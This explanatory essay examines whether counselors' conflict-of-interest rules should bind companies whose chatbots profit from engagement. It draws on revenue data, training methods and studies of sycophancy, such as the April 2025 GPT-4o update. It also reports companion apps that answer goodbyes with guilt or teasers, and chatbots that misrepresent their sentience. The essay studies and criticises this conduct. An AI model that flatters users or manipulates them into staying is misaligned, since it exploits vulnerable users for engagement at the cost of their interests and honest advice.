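# Should engagement-optimized AI assistants be bound by counselors' conflict-of-interest rules?

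## Conflicts of interest and chatbots that profit from use

A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to judge for another has an interest of their own that could sway the judgment, whether or not it does. Counseling occupations restrict such conflicts, largely because clients cannot easily check the advice they get. Psychotherapists, financial advisers and clergy who counsel all have duties that limit how far their own income, wishes or standing may shape what they tell the people who depend on them. These duties differ considerably in content and even more in how binding they are.

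Chatbots, programs that reply to users in ordinary language, now give very large numbers of people help similar to a counselor's. Some of the companies that run them gain when people use them more. The industry calls this use engagement, which includes time spent, messages sent, return visits, and subscriptions kept. Whether counselors' conflict-of-interest rules should bind those companies is an open question in law and ethics. It is difficult partly because the rules for therapists and clergy developed around individual practitioners, while a chatbot is a product that a company sells.

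In a hypothetical case, a woman separates from her husband and talks to a general-purpose assistant on her phone every night for eight weeks. Much of the talk is about grief, but she also asks how to invest a $60,000 settlement she has in savings and whether her faith permits divorce. By the eighth week, the assistant has stored her income, her husband's name, the hours when she can't sleep, and what she is afraid of.

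If she had taken all this to people instead, a therapist would have owed her treatment aimed at her recovery, and would have had to end it once she no longer needed it. An adviser would have owed her a recommendation that suited her circumstances and disclosure of any commission on it. A pastor would have owed her confidentiality and an honest answer about the church's teaching, though mostly as a matter of trust and church discipline, since American states do not license clergy as such. What does the company behind the assistant owe her?

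In the United States, a chatbot company owes its users roughly what the seller of any consumer service owes: it must not deceive them, and it may be liable if a defective product injures them. A few newer statutes add to those duties. The usual view is that the company is not a user's fiduciary, meaning a person or firm legally bound to act in another's interest in a matter entrusted to it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on how designers might build assistants as "digital fiduciaries", starts from the premise that conversational AI has no such duty today. It notes that when a user's interest conflicts with an advertiser's, the system could favor the advertiser without the user's knowledge. Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner interviewed in Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), said, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary."

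### Conflict, bias and harm

Suppose the company judges its product team by how many users come back each night. In the sixth week the woman asks whether she should join a divorce support group that meets on weekday evenings. The company has a conflict of interest even before the assistant replies. If the reply plays down the group, it is biased, and if she then stays at home and grows more isolated, she is harmed. But the conflict exists even if the assistant recommends the group warmly, or if she ignores a biased reply and goes anyway.

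Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the conflict itself because a biased act is so hard to prove. If a chatbot is lukewarm about support groups, its answer looks like ordinary caution, and the user has no other conversations to compare it with. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, which applies fiduciary theory to AI developers, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaks her duty by choosing the investment with her own profit at stake, even if it earns the trust a good return. The law is less strict in many other settings, where a professional may continue despite a conflict after disclosing it and getting the client's consent, so the trustee's case does not show that every provider with a conflict is already in the wrong.

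A therapist who charges by the session has much the same financial interest in a returning client as a chatbot company has in a returning user. Earning that income is not disloyal in itself. Lange accepts that a developer may run a profitable business and weigh commercial factors. The objection is to letting those factors shape the product at the user's expense.

Complaints about chatbots tend to conflate two duties, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids putting one's own interest, or a third party's, ahead of the interest of the person served. An adviser breaches it if he moves the woman's $60,000 into a fund because it pays him a commission, when an equivalent, cheaper fund is available. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention to avoid foreseeable harm. An adviser breaches it if he puts the whole sum into one company's shares without asking whether she will need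 the money for a deposit in the spring, even if he earns no commission. Better training would help the careless adviser but would not stop the disloyal one.

For a chatbot company, care includes a duty to look for harm. Lange argues that a developer who could detect harm building up over months of conversation, but does not try, has failed in care whether or not the harm was preventable. The company is better placed than the woman to notice such harm, because she reads her exchanges one at a time while it holds all of them, along with those of other users who write at two in the morning.

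Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can breach both duties. Lange traces it to a standard training method in which human raters score replies and the model learns to produce what scores well. Raters like agreement, so the tendency appears whatever the company's revenue model. At that stage it is a failure of competence, but it becomes a failure of loyalty when the company knows about the flattery and leaves it in place because removing it would reduce engagement.

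### How a rule can bind, and whom

A duty on paper matters only if somebody can enforce it, and counselors' duties reach them by four routes.

A professional association's code binds its members, and the association can usually do no more than censure or expel those who break it. It cannot discipline nonmembers, although courts sometimes look to a code as evidence of what competent practitioners do.

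Under a licensing system, the state reserves a title or a kind of practice for people who meet its requirements. A licensing board can suspend or revoke a therapist's right to work, and this is the main threat that therapists face. Licensing assumes there is an applicant whose qualifications can be examined, and it does not cover activities outside the reserved field, which is one reason it is a poor fit for general conversation with a machine.

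Statutes and regulations apply to anyone who does what they describe, whether or not they belong to a professional association, and can be written for companies as easily as for individuals. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the main federal law on paid investment advice, covers firms. A public authority normally enforces these laws through fines or court orders. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute without waiting for the authority to act.

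Courts can impose liability without a dedicated statute. An injured person can sue for negligence, breach of fiduciary duty or a defective product, and a judge or jury then decides what the defendant should have done. The process is slow and generally requires proof of a loss, which fits poorly with the idea that a conflict of interest is wrong even when it harms nobody.

The ways of enforcing professional rules overlap. A therapist who begins a sexual relationship with a client can lose their professional membership and license, have to pay damages and, in many American states, face prosecution. The company behind a general-purpose assistant usually belongs to no counseling association and holds no counseling license, so a rule borrowed from a professional code could currently bind it only through statute, regulation or liability.

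Conflict-of-interest rules should bind the provider, meaning the company that controls an assistant's training, configuration and sale. Where several companies split that control, each should be bound for its part. A model has no money to pay a fine and no livelihood to lose. More importantly, the conflict of interest is the provider's, because the provider receives the revenue and decides what training rewards, what the assistant remembers and when to send users reminders to come back.

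Control over a chatbot is often split between firms. One firm may build a companion app on a model that another firm trained, so the app company writes the personality and sends the notifications, while the model's developer chose the training objectives. Lange would have the duties follow control, with loyalty binding whoever sets the objectives that affect users and care binding whoever is responsible for monitoring and intervention. This account may not cover a model that a user downloads and runs at home, and Lange leaves open who, if anyone, would owe duties there. Control alone does not create a duty of loyalty, since an employer also has wide power over an employee's interests without being a fiduciary. What else would give a provider that duty is a further legal question.

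### How providers earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and usage-based fees from developers. Other providers use some mix of these, and companion apps also sell extras. The incentive to increase engagement differs by source of income.

Advertising links revenue to use most directly, because more visits mean more chances to show ads. ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026, and according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the program has since spread to 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Its annualized revenue was $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the chief financial officer's figure of $3 billion from early December, which followed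 a Cyber Monday spike; the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period. Only users of the Free and Go plans see the ads, and they also talk least about work. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of requests on Free and 57.6% on Go were unrelated to work in September 2026. If the woman in the example uses ChatGPT for free, advertisers are paying to reach users like her.

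A flat monthly subscription gives the provider a weaker incentive to prolong conversations. Each extra message uses computing power the provider must pay for and brings in no extra fee, so a subscriber who chats for hours may lose the provider money. The provider still benefits from engagement because it needs subscribers to renew, but renewal depends more on habit and attachment than on long sessions. A provider can also earn renewals by being useful.

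Companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship over many conversations, are a harder case. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) distinguishes them from general-purpose AI as "designed for attachment, not just engagement." Providers commonly offer basic conversation for free and charge for voice calls, longer memory or a more intimate mode. Customers then pay to deepen the relationship, and the provider's income depends on how much it matters to them.

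When a provider sells to businesses and developers, its paying customer is the business or developer rather than the person using the chatbot. An employer who pays for staff accounts has good reason to dislike idle chat. But usage fees rise with volume, and the developer paying them may itself run a companion app.

A company can therefore profit from use without its assistant being engagement-optimized. An engagement-optimized assistant is a chatbot whose training, design or business targets reward engagement itself, not only benefit to the user. Lange's classification of metrics helps to distinguish the two. A signal that tracks whether the user benefited creates no conflict, and loyalty requires optimizing for it. A satisfaction score, such as a thumbs-up, is an imperfect measure of benefit, and relying on it is at first a question of care. A retention or revenue metric creates a conflict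 of interest when it feeds into decisions about how the assistant behaves. If two companies each charge $20 a month, but one uses retention figures to guide training and the other uses them only in its finance department, only the first has this conflict. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell such companies apart. How much these targets actually change what a chatbot says is an empirical question that the definition leaves open.

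### How many people ask

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. The largest category of their requests is what the company calls "practical guidance", at 28.1%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Requests unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. These percentages come from an automated classifier that sorts a million messages a month from adult consumers, and "practical guidance" includes a great deal of harmless how-to advice.

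Confiding makes up a small share of ChatGPT use. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of 2025 data, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. With 2.5 billion messages sent daily, that is still close to 50 million a day.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Fewer, 4%, use them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, asked a wider question and found that 16% of adults had sought information about their mental health from AI in the past year.

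The shares are higher among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a professional. Of those who had used a chatbot this way, 63% had told nobody, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. The researchers discount this last result because it may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice.

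There is less data on financial and spiritual advice, but it shows the same pattern. Citing a Gallup poll, Morga reported that about one in five Americans who sought financial advice in the past year used AI (the headline omits the qualifier and says 20% of all Americans). Among millennials and younger adults who sought advice, about a quarter asked AI, more than went to a professional adviser. Barna, a firm that studies American religion, found that about a third of practicing Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026) reports that nearly one in three US adults consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's.

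The broadest data on young people come from a Gallup study, published in November 2026, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 33% is far above Pew's 4%, but Gallup's respondents were younger and mostly outside the United States, and using a chatbot as a companion may not involve much attachment. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, though those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out chatbots, whether chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The first possibility alone would be reason for concern about conflicts of interest, because many of the users who provide a companion company's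 engagement would have been lonely before they started.

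## How engagement incentives shape what a chatbot says

Showing that an engagement incentive harms a chatbot's users requires evidence that the incentive exists, that it changes replies, and that users are harmed as a result. Arguments about chatbots often treat a retention target as proof of harm. For most consumer chatbots, the provider's sources of income are enough to establish the incentive. Showing that the incentive changes replies requires evidence about training and testing, some of which providers have published. Harm is the hardest to establish because a conversation that left someone more isolated can look the same in a provider's records as one that helped.

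### How a rating becomes a reply

Developers first train a chatbot's model on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not at answering a question. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company scores at this stage: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. The company chooses these criteria and how much each one counts, and its own interests can influence the chatbot's replies through both choices.

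People cannot score every reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick one. The reward model gives the replies scores r₁ and r₂, and the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) puts the probability that a rater prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first reply scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

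Training a chatbot on raters' choices does not record the reasons for them, so over many rounds, raters' slight preference for flattery can teach the chatbot to flatter habitually.

A chatbot's replies also depend heavily on the question its raters answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. If they had instead judged which reply would help the person more, the same method could well have produced a different chatbot.

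Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from ordinary users instead of paid raters. They are cheap and plentiful, and the people who click have a real problem at stake. The weakness of this satisfaction metric, as Lange calls it, is that users click just after reading a reply, before they have acted on it. Suppose the separated woman in the earlier example gives a thumbs-up to a reply that puts all the blame on her husband. She may learn only months later, in mediation, that the advice was bad.

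OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how rewarding user approval can contribute to sycophancy. The company rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, changing how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, partly by adding a reward for thumbs-up clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

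OpenAI had tested the update before release, with mostly good results. It ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing them with everyone else. Thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that these users liked the model, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

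If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, giving more weight to users' approval changed the tone of a very widely used assistant within days. That supports the claim that scoring choices change replies, but it is much weaker evidence of a conflict of interest. The new reward was a satisfaction score, and OpenAI's account mentions no reward for retention. The company also withdrew a version that its test users had liked, which is hard to reconcile with keeping flattery to protect engagement. OpenAI's use of usage patterns from the live trial to help decide which model people would get comes closer to a conflict.

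### When return visits count

Suppose a provider tries two styles of reply on similar groups of users. Style A is candid and tends to resolve the matter at hand. Style B is warmer and usually leaves something open. Users rate A at 4.4 out of 5 and come back 3 times a week, while they rate B at 4.2 and come back 5 times. The provider scores each style as its rating plus *w* times weekly visits, where *w* is the weight it puts on a visit.

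| Weight on a visit (*w*) | Style A: 4.4 + 3*w* | Style B: 4.2 + 5*w* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.20 | A |
| 0.05 | 4.55 | 4.45 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.70 | 4.70 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 5.20 | B |

Users rate A 0.2 points higher, but B has two more visits, so B scores higher overall once 2*w* exceeds 0.2, or *w* exceeds 0.1.

Nobody at the company has to intend manipulation. An engineer might set *w* at 0.2 because people tend to return to things they find useful, and that would lead to the loose ends in style B. The engineer's reasoning is plausible, since B's users may come back because it helps them with more things. But the score gives a visit from a dependent user the same value as a visit from a satisfied one. Any weight on visits also adds a retention metric, of the kind Lange counts as a conflict of interest.

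A provider can give weight to visits without writing such a formula. For example, it might train only on ratings but release whichever model keeps more users. If it chooses which model to release by visits alone, it won't choose one with style A, however large that style's lead in ratings.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early experiment in optimizing replies for engagement by Chai, a company that runs a companion app. Chai trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from user behavior, and the app then discarded candidate replies that scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Selecting among replies was enough to produce these gains, even though the underlying model, GPT-J, was tiny and clumsy by current standards.

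Meta's work is more recent and much more elaborate. Nie and colleagues say they aimed to raise the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of periods in a test week in which the average user engages at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who do. The team built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It tested each of these eight against the version then in use, in seven-day trials with randomly assigned users. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

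Training a model requires a score for each reply, so a week's engagement figures can't be used directly. Instead, the team mainly used a reward model built on the annotators' rankings. It also used predictions of what users would do next, including whether they would send another message within ten minutes. The team used that prediction and predicted thumbs-up reactions to choose examples for further training.

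Lange's categories are hard to apply to the ten-minute signal. Nie and colleagues interpret a quick reply as a sign that the user found the content engaging and satisfactory, which makes it a satisfaction metric. But people also reply quickly when an answer made no sense, and a critic could as easily call the signal a small retention metric. The ambiguity matters little in Meta's case because the team mainly judged success in the live trials by engagement.

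As engagement rose, the share of replies with positive sentiment went from about 45% to 60%, the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and unnecessary refusals in users' conversations dropped from over 20% to under 5%. The team had set out to fix some of these faults directly, so the engagement target does not explain every change, and many users would welcome fewer lectures and refusals. The team optimized too hard in the twelfth version. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but emoji use jumped and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards tried to keep that win rate below 65%.

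Nie and colleagues describe assessing their models on engagement, safety and how well characters follow instructions. A user who had become more isolated over the week could have raised the engagement figures without affecting the other two measures. The trials are therefore strong evidence that providers can optimize replies for engagement, and that at least one very large provider did so, but they do not show whether users benefited.

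### Memory, personas and reminders

Some of a provider's influence comes from the product features around the model, and memory is the clearest example. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce, settlement and trouble sleeping can give her better help and spare her from repeating a painful story. But she loses that history if she switches to another assistant. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

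A persona can lengthen conversations with no change to the underlying model. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used different versions of ChatGPT. Those with text only spent 4.35 minutes a day on it, compared with 5.56 for those with a professional-sounding voice and 6.16 for those with a more expressive, emotionally responsive voice. Meta got a similar effect with a version that could send images without being asked, which raised breadth by 2.1%, though that version also included other improvements.

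What a chatbot persona claims about itself is also associated with longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* analyzed the logs of people who had often talked to chatbots at great length, some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. On average, the rest of a conversation ran more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and a person falling in love with a chatbot would probably keep talking whatever it replied. But training that rewarded long conversations would tend to reward these messages too, whether or not they cause people to talk longer.

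Reminders reach users who have already closed the app. The provider chooses their timing and wording, and can make them personal if the chatbot remembers past conversations. "How did the call with the lawyer go?" is a considerate question from a friend, but it may also be a very effective way to bring the woman in the example back at eleven at night. A provider can test reminders just as it tests replies, and the obvious measure is how many people open the app.

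Outsiders can at least check the wording of replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI, includes a test for "engagement hooks" that go beyond what the user asked for. These include cliffhangers, unfinished threads that give the user a reason to return, and attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away. They also include "Come back anytime", which many good therapists say to departing clients, so a high score would not by itself show manipulation.

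### What happens when users say goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just signaled that they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

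They then tested six companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said it was leaving. The researchers sorted the apps' replies by hand and counted a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel they were leaving too soon, tempted the user with something to stay for, implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for a response, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back.

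| App | Manipulative answers, out of 200 | Share | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The rate across the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such cases, which shows that a companion app can let users leave.

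The table only loosely fits the idea that business models shape replies. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although it carried advertising and its researchers had published a method two years earlier for training chatbots to retain users. The audit also cannot show why the other apps answered as they did. On several of them, the auditors talked to popular characters, which may have been clingy because their creators wrote them that way or because the model had absorbed a lot of romantic fiction. A provider that sees the pattern and does nothing is still responsible for it, but failing to correct the pattern is different from designing it.

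The effect on users is clearer because the researchers tested it with random assignment. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative farewells prolonged the chat. People stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

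Curiosity explained the extra time people spent after the teaser, and anger led people to write more after the pushier messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser was just as effective after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it works without much of a bond between the person and the chatbot.

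A minute and a half is short, and the participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot. Still, the experiment separates engagement from benefit unusually well. A provider that measured only messages sent would have counted every tactic as an improvement.

### Flattery and its effects

Sycophancy is subtler than a chatbot's plea to stay, and it appears in general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 prompts. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

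Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticized them. Those who got affirmation rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined themselves in a dispute they had read about. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% better and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again.

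This complicates the worked example, where candor got higher ratings but the alternative brought more visits. If people both rate flattery higher and return more often for it, flattery scores higher at any value of *w*, including zero. A provider could then remove every retention metric from its training and still produce a sycophantic assistant.

The experiments have limits. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They were therefore comparing flattery with condemnation, and some of the gap may come from people's dislike of being condemned. The "dependence" in the title is based on what people said they would do, since the researchers did not track whether anyone came back. They tested the models between March and August 2025, so the percentages describe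 models that newer ones have replaced.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the first of these problems and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral version set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters where agreement might do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

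By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This happened even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. But users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no different.

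The effects are modest. Satisfaction fell by 0.19 points, on a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can add up when hundreds of millions of people use such systems. They did not find that the effects fell mainly on people with weak social ties. Three weeks is too short to know whether the change would grow, level off or fade.

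### Time, loneliness and benefit

The trial by Fang and colleagues is the most widely cited evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier, and it is easy to read too much into it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but not how long people talked. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes, though a few used it for much longer.

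Participants who talked to the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but it could not adjust for events during the month. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might well talk to the chatbot more and also feel lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks among participants as a whole, but that result is also hard to interpret because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

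At equal levels of use, people who had the expressive voice version ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who had text only, though these advantages shrank as daily use rose. This comparison is not quite fair, because the voice itself made people talk longer. Still, the version people used most did not clearly do the most harm, so these results give little support to a rule that treats every engaging feature as suspect.

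*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2024)* also provides direct evidence of benefit. In a week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, although loneliness fell in that group too. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which leaves out anyone who found the chats unhelpful and quit. The relief seems real, at least for an evening, and that is valuable to someone who cannot sleep. A week-long experiment cannot show whether it lasts for months.

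The evidence for harm is therefore incomplete, because none of these trials follows the whole path from a retention target, through altered replies, to a user who is worse off. Cheng and Ibrahim instructed their chatbots to be sycophantic, and their results show how flattery affects people. Meta and Chai optimized for engagement and reported the effect on engagement. Connecting these findings is reasonable, since flattery raises people's stated wish to return and providers can train on return visits, but the last step remains an inference.

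### How providers answer

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that the product is useful. When it announced advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. Return visits may well indicate usefulness, but a promise about time spent does not cover them, and they decided the outcome in the worked example. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update also lists usage patterns among the results it examines before a release, though only the company knows how much weight it gives them.

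After that episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when live trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. A provider that keeps these promises can collect retention data without letting it override everything else.

People's preference for sycophantic chatbots is another argument for offering them, and it has some force, but people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have not really agreed to be flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Someone who has spent the day in a custody dispute may knowingly want comfort in the evening, and a company that withheld the sycophantic version would be making that choice for them. Yet the people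 who chose this version mostly said that it understood them or was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of Cheng's participants described a flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

Providers can also argue that manipulation is bad business because customers who feel used will leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from an invented app. When the chatbot begged or pretended to grab the user's arm, people's intention to quit averaged 70 and 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. But after the "one more thing" message, which had kept people talking longest, it averaged 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral farewell.

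## Therapists: the rule against exploiting a client's dependence

Psychotherapists could keep clients with many of the techniques that keep people talking to chatbots, but their professional codes forbid them to exploit the people they treat. The main American code for psychologists is the *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) of the American Psychological Association (APA). Professional counselors, who usually train to master's level, have the *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) of the American Counseling Association (ACA).

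Both associations are revising their codes. The latest edition of the psychologists' code is the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Carll reports in *Revision of APA Ethics Code* that its only amendment since 2010 concerned torture. The standards on conflicts of interest therefore keep their 2010 wording. A replacement was still a draft in August 2026, when the task force writing it was due to discuss it at the association's convention, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

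Counselors may get a new code sooner. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from the National Board for Certified Counselors, gave fall 2026 as the target for adopting a shorter code, with separate guidelines on subjects such as artificial intelligence. As of late November, the American Counseling Association had posted no news of the new code's adoption, so the 2014 text is the safer guide.

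### What the codes require

Standard 3.06, the psychologists' general rule on conflicts of interest, applies before treatment begins. Under it, a psychologist must decline a professional role if she has a financial, personal or other interest that one could reasonably expect to impair her objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or to expose the client to harm or exploitation. The standard has no exception for a client who knows about the interest and accepts it.

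The code defines "reasonable" as the prevailing professional judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. Most psychologists in private practice charge for their time, so charging an ordinary fee doesn't disqualify them. Chatbot providers don't belong to a comparable profession. If a legislature copied the standard and let the industry's prevailing judgment define "reasonable", the companies with the conflict of interest would set their own limits.

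Standard 3.05 covers multiple relationships, in which a psychologist treats someone and also has another role with that person or somebody close to them. It forbids those that could impair the psychologist's work or that risk exploiting or harming the client. It permits others, such as when the only psychologist in a small town has to buy groceries from a client. A companion app that consoles a user about her divorce, plays her boyfriend and sells her a more intimate mode combines roles that a psychologist would have to keep separate.

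Standard 3.08 forbids psychologists from exploiting people over whom they have authority, including clients. The code does not define exploitation, but its cross-references to rules on fees, barter and sexual contact indicate what the drafters had in mind. That may be enough for a board of psychologists judging a colleague, but an engineer deciding whether an 11 p.m. reminder is exploitative would need more specific guidance.

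Under standard 5.05, psychologists may not ask for testimonials from current therapy clients or anyone else whose circumstances leave them open to undue influence. A grateful client finds it hard to refuse, and her praise may reflect her attachment to the therapist more than the results of the therapy. An app that asks for a five-star review just after a consoling conversation raises the same problem.

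Standard 10.10 conflicts most with an engagement target. Psychologists must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They normally discuss the ending with the client first and suggest other sources of help where appropriate. The counselors' code has nearly the same rule but differs more on other points.

| Subject | Psychologists (APA) | Counselors (ACA) |
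|---|---|---|
| Intimacy with former clients | No sexual contact for two years, and afterwards only in the most unusual circumstances | No sexual or romantic relationship for five years, and afterwards only after a written assessment of the risks |
| Testimonials | No requests to current therapy clients or vulnerable people | No requests to former clients either |
| Ending treatment | Required when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or suffers harm from it | Same duty; counselors may also stop if the client does not pay |

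The counselors' code is also more explicit about online behavior. It bans romantic relationships, including electronic ones, with current clients, and it bars counselors from having personal relationships with them over social media. Counselors may promote their own products to clients only if they don't deceive them or unduly influence vulnerable people.

### Why clients need protection

Clients tell therapists things they have told nobody else, so a therapist knows what would most easily hurt or persuade them. Clients also have trouble judging the quality of their therapy. A client who feels better after three months can't easily tell whether the treatment helped or she would have recovered anyway, and a client who leaves a session upset may still have done something useful in it.

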